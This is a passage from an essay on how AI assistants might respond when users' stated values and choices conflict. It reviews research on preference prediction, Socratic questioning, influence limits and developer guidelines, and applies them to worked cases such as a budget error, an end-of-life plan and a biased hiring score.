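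Predicting what someone will decide is harder still. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an AI system interview 46 adults for about an hour each, with follow-up questions. The participants then answered 25 questions, most of them dilemmas in which values conflicted. A model given the full transcripts predicted their answers with 40.0% accuracy, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person and 40.7% for always guessing the most common answer. The transcripts did contain information about the participants, because they helped the model guess personality types. But for 85% of the wrong predictions that Su and colleagues examined, an AI auditor found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. Knowing that the mother is ambitious and devoted to her daughter doesn't tell us what she will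 do when the two conflict.

A model could still make the proposed study easier to run by searching a participant's messages for possible commitments and showing her a list, with the messages it relied on. She could then delete any commitments she doesn't hold, reword the others and add any that never came up in chat, before rating them herself.

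## What should an assistant do when it notices an inconsistency?

An assistant that notices an inconsistency usually can't tell what caused it, but it has to respond anyway, even if only by doing what the user asked. Researchers have proposed several policies, which differ mainly in whether they rely on a rule, on the user or on the assistant's own judgment.

### A rule to apply or a question to ask

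*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) defends building rules such as transitivity into AI systems. The paper objects to training a system to match people's observed behaviour, because people are better at stating sensible principles than at following them. Someone may accept transitivity and still choose A over B, B over C, and C over A because there are too many options to keep track of. A system that learned from those choices would copy that person's confusion instead of serving their interests.

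One program asks a person to compare two options at a time, infers further preferences by transitivity, and skips the questions those preferences already answer. Someone choosing among ten flats has 45 possible pairs to compare, but nine well-chosen comparisons can be enough to rank them all.

This saves time for someone with a stable ranking. But the renter described earlier prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the program asks her about A and B, then B and C, it ranks A first. If it asks about B and C, then C and A, it ranks B first. If it asks about C and A, then A and B, it ranks C first. The order of the questions determines which flat the program ranks first, and she never learns that her answers would have conflicted.

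Rodemann and colleagues also report an experiment comparing two methods of generating text by computer. The first method's text scored closer to human writing, while the second's scored higher on a formula that rewards coherence and variety. About two-thirds of human judges found the second method's text more coherent, so imitating people isn't always the best way to please them. But the researchers still relied on people's judgments to decide which text was better. If a user understands an axiom and rejects it, as many people in the revision experiments seem to have done, her judgment should count too.

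*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) proposes that the assistant ask questions and leave the conclusion to the user, as a good philosophy tutor does. Such a tutor makes sure a student has faced the main questions about a subject but doesn't try to win the student over. The aim is what Koralus calls erotetic equilibrium, a judgment the person would keep whichever relevant questions she considered. For example, someone ordering dinner in a hurry might choose fish and vegetables, and would choose the same after thinking about it. If the app shows a banner with today's most popular dish, she might order that instead for fear of missing out, a reason she would reject on reflection.

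A question can change someone's mind and still leave the new view her own, because she answers it by her own standards. Koralus accepts that asking questions doesn't guarantee this, since a manipulator can ask them too. If the assistant asks the mother whether her daughter will remember her being there, it is arguing for Sundays. The assistant also has to know when to stop, because endless questions lead to paralysis. Someone enjoying dinner with friends, for example, has no duty to consider whether people at another table would be better friends.

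There is little evidence yet that an assistant can do this well. Koralus cites an experiment in which conversations with AI lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but evidence can refute those theories. The young arthritis patients who valued an aid's questions are a closer parallel, though their liking the questions doesn't show that they made better decisions. Questions also favour reasons that are easy to put into words, so a user may give too little weight to quiet Sundays.

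### A role to fill or a process to protect

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences can't be the target, because they are incomplete, change over time and depend partly on other people. They think developers should aim for the standards of a good assistant, which everyone affected would have to negotiate. They suggest that such an assistant wouldn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or that her wishes in one setting apply in another. When options are hard to compare, it would inform her about them without favoring one. It would respect her values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and let them change. It would also respect other people, so it might refuse to help her harm them.

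This approach allows simple rules in simple settings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people buying groceries are usually willing to trade quality against cost, so an assistant can use a single score there. The approach also fits what we expect from human advisers. An accountant should mention an unpaid tax bill, but a travel agent shouldn't comment on a client's marriage.

However, two of the proposed standards conflict in the weekend case. The assistant has some reason not to book the shifts if the mother's values take priority over her request, but it should book them if it is supposed to stay agnostic about hard choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim that their list is final, and a fuller one would have to resolve this conflict.

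Kanwal and Tran focus on how the assistant changes its user over time. They would require that she later endorse the changes, and they would limit both the size of any shift the assistant causes and the conflict among her preferences. They also say the assistant shouldn't make her factual errors worse and should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. They give the example of someone who works to support their family until the work undermines their commitment to the family. Revising the income goal may then restore coherence. That is good advice for a mother who works only for the money, but if she also loves her job, treating it as a means to an income settles the conflict against her work.

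Their limit on influence would catch some of these mistakes. It compares a person's expected preferences with the assistant to those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. If Δ<sub>*t*</sub> is the gap at time *t*, the gaps must stay within a budget *B*:

Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub> + … + Δ<sub>*T*</sub> ≤ *B*

Suppose the mother would give family 60 points out of 100 without the assistant, and the assistant's remarks raise this to 62, 64 and 66 over three months. The gaps of 2, 4 and 6 add up to 12, so a budget of 10 would rule this out even if her choices became more consistent. In practice, nobody can observe what she would have valued without the assistant, and people may disagree about the right baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education it might be a human tutor.

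### Saying nothing unless asked

The assistant could also make the schedule the mother asked for without mentioning the inconsistency. She didn't ask for a review of her life. The assistant sees only part of that life, and the inconsistency may be in its estimates of what she wants rather than in her goals. Saying nothing also avoids the risk of talking her out of one of them.

Kanwal and Tran discuss a criterion, proposed by Carroll and colleagues, that comes close to this policy. Under it, an action is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences under consideration. Suppose flagging the inconsistency would lead the mother to turn down shifts. That would be better by the preferences she stated in spring, but worse if her work has since come to matter more to her. Flagging therefore fails the test, while doing nothing always passes because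 it is as good as itself. Kanwal and Tran object that such a cautious criterion would often lead to inaction.

Staying silent works poorly for oversights, because someone who has lost count of her weekends doesn't know there is anything to ask about. A standing request solves part of this problem. In January the mother could tell her assistant to warn her whenever she books a third weekend in a month. The warning in March would then follow her own instruction, which she could cancel at any time.

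### What developers have published

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to speak frankly and to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. It also wants Claude's helpfulness to reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", rather than a desire to please the user or naive instruction-following. Anthropic uses the document in training but warns that Claude's outputs may not always match it.

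In the weekend case, care for the mother's deeper interests is a reason to mention the weekends, and respect for her judgment is a reason to book them. Claude could do both, but these principles don't determine how often it should raise the subject or whether being frank includes telling her that she is making a mistake.

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, because rules can't cover every situation. They worry that a rule such as always recommending professional help could teach Claude to care more about protecting itself than about the user. Similarly, a rule to point out every contradiction could make an assistant pedantic. Judgment is less predictable, as they acknowledge, so a user can't know in advance what Claude will raise. They see a stronger case for firm rules when errors would be severe or judgment may be unreliable. A ban on silently correcting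 people's values seems to meet both conditions, since the user may never notice the error and an assistant has only weak evidence about which value should change.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced an earlier update that reinforced a commitment to users' freedom to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions, while keeping safeguards against real harm. This commitment supports a user who wants to argue that her career should come before her family, but it doesn't settle whether an assistant should bring up a conflict she hasn't mentioned.

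### Which adviser people choose

Users might be more willing to hear about a conflict from an assistant that shares their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people in the United States and Britain to complete a values questionnaire and then read eight everyday dilemmas. Three AI advisers gave advice on each dilemma based on the person's answers. The table shows the paper's example of someone who values caring for those close to them above achievement and is considering a promotion that would reduce time with their children. The percentages cover all eight dilemmas.

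| What the adviser shares | Recommendation | Reason given | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons only | Take the promotion | The extra money will help you care for your children in the long run | 40% |
| Decision and reasons | Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for them | 31% |
| Decision only | Keep the family time | Saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer | 29% |

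This result has a simpler explanation than the one Park and colleagues suggest, which is that people like to hear an alternative that appeals to their own values. Two of the three advisers always recommended the same option, so people who favoured that option split their choices between them, while those who favoured the other had only one adviser to pick. If 40% favoured the other option and nobody cared about the reasons, the shares would be about 40%, 30% and 30%, which is almost exactly what happened. Sharing the person's reasons made no detectable difference to how people chose between the two advisers who recommended the same option.

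The researchers also inferred each person's decision from the questionnaire. Someone who values care above achievement might still want the promotion, perhaps to pay school fees. The adviser classed as disagreeing with her would then have been the only one recommending what she wanted.

The results on how much control people would hand over are clearer. Participants considered six new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates. They declined to consult any of the advisers in 12% of cases, but refused to let any of them act in 38%. People whose questionnaires showed the strongest priorities were the most reluctant to accept help. They declined to consult an adviser 17% of the time, compared with 5% for those with the weakest, and refused help drafting messages 41% of the time, compared with 16%. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that a user who welcomes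 an assistant's advice about her weekends hasn't agreed to let it change her plans.

### Four cases

Suppose a user asks for help with her monthly budget. She earns £2,400 and budgets £1,100 for rent, £450 for food, £600 for childcare and £400 for savings. She writes the total as £2,350, but it is £2,550, so she is £150 short instead of £50 ahead. The assistant should tell her this directly, because her request for help includes getting the sums right, and a Socratic question would waste her time. But it should let her choose what to cut, since the arithmetic doesn't determine that. Quietly reducing her savings to £250 would balance the budget but make that choice for her.

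In the second case, a man writes in his end-of-life plan that he wants to die at home and that he wants every treatment that might prolong his life. These wishes may never conflict, but they will if he develops pneumonia that only a hospital can treat, and by then he may be unable to speak. Saying nothing is the assistant's worst option. Requiring him to rank the two wishes isn't much better, because he might invent a ranking just to finish the form.

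The assistant could follow Koralus and ask the user what he would want if he had pneumonia and doctors expected him to be home within a week. He might decide to go to hospital only if he is likely to return home, which respects both wishes. If he can't decide, the plan should record his uncertainty and could name someone he trusts to make the choice. The assistant shouldn't reword the plan to hide the inconsistency, because doctors might then act on a preference he never had. Kanwal and Tran would want the assistant to ask him later whether he endorses the change, but that may be impossible.

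In the weekend case, the assistant should build the schedule the mother asked for. It could then point out the conflict neutrally and offer to keep count or drop the subject. If she replies that the work pays the school fees, the assistant should correct its notes and not argue. If she hadn't realised how many weekends it was, it can help her turn some down. Mentioning the conflict once is reasonable because an unnecessary remark takes only a few seconds of her time, and she could otherwise lose months of Sundays to an oversight. Repeating the remark every week would pressure her, however neutral the wording.

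The last case is the manager who says she hires on merit but marks down applicants with foreign names. She asks the assistant to write up her scores for two applicants with the same qualifications and test results. She gave one an 8 out of 10 and the other, who has a foreign name, a 5. The assistant should first ask about the difference, because there may be a good reason that isn't in the file. If there isn't one, it should tell her that the score looks unfair and refuse to invent a justification for it.

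Neutral flagging would be wrong here, because it would treat giving up on merit as an acceptable way for the manager to become consistent. Transitivity doesn't help either, since she could discriminate with a transitive ranking. The standards of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues handle this case best because they include respect for people other than the user. Kanwal and Tran also accept that comparing an assistant with minimal intervention isn't enough when someone's existing preferences involve discrimination. The assistant should object because of the harm to the applicant, so its objection would be the same if the manager had never claimed to hire on merit.

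### How much the assistant should say

Whether flagging inconsistencies is worthwhile depends partly on how often flags catch real mistakes. Suppose one flag in ten catches a mistake that would have cost the user £50, and each flag costs her £2 in time and irritation. Ten flags then cost £20 and save £50. If only one in fifty catches such a mistake, it takes £100 of flags to save the same £50. An assistant should therefore be more willing to mention a wrong total than an apparent change in preference, which is less likely to be a mistake.

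When the stakes are higher, catching a mistake does more good, so the assistant is justified in pointing out a possible one on weaker evidence. But steering someone the wrong way also does more harm, which is a reason not to recommend a side when the person's values conflict. The assistant should ask more questions about the man's plan than about the mother's schedule, but it shouldn't push him harder toward an answer.

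Whether a choice can be reversed mostly affects when the assistant should mention a conflict. If the mother can still cancel a shift, the assistant can book it and mention the conflict afterward. If she asks it to send her resignation letter, it should raise any conflict first. But a series of reversible choices can add up to something permanent, such as a year of Sundays spent at work.

If the mother asks what it would do, the assistant can go further and give conditional advice, since refusing to answer would be unhelpful. It might suggest asking for weekday overtime if she works weekends only for the fees, and keeping some of the shifts if she would miss the work itself. She can then see which assumption the advice depends on and correct it. A user's permission covers only their own affairs, so the manager can't make the low score acceptable by asking the assistant not to comment on it.

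### Choosing what to flag

Even neutral flags can push someone in one direction if the assistant chooses them selectively. Suppose its records contain 50 occasions when the mother's work crowded out her family and 50 when her family crowded out her work. If it mentions 34 of the first kind and only 6 of the second, she will hear mostly about letting her family down.

Defenders of nudging often answer this kind of objection by saying that influence is inevitable. In a passage that Koralus discusses, Sunstein counts even a sunny day or a full moon as part of the architecture of our choices. Koralus replies that this stretches the word "architecture" too far, like calling unexplored rainforest a garden, and that many choices come out the same however someone presents them. This is a good reply to the idea that all influence is alike, but it doesn't excuse the assistant. Unlike a full moon, an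 assistant has developers who train it and decide what it should notice.

Never mentioning the weekends also affects how many she works, so silence doesn't avoid the problem. The assistant can at least apply the same threshold in both directions, for example by mentioning any stated commitment that she has broken three times in a month. It can also show her the commitments it is tracking and let her edit them. If she deletes "family comes first", the assistant should stop comparing her calendar with that statement.

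She still couldn't easily discover that it had flagged 34 conflicts of one kind and 6 of the other, because she never sees the ones it left out. Koralus makes the related point that when everyone receives different personalised nudges, people have no shared experience on which to base a complaint. Developers or outside auditors would need to compare flagged and unflagged conflicts across many users. Equal numbers wouldn't prove that the assistant was fair, since some conflicts matter more than others. An audit would also miss anything a user had never told the assistant, so if the mother gave up singing in a choir and never mentioned it, the records would contain no conflict.
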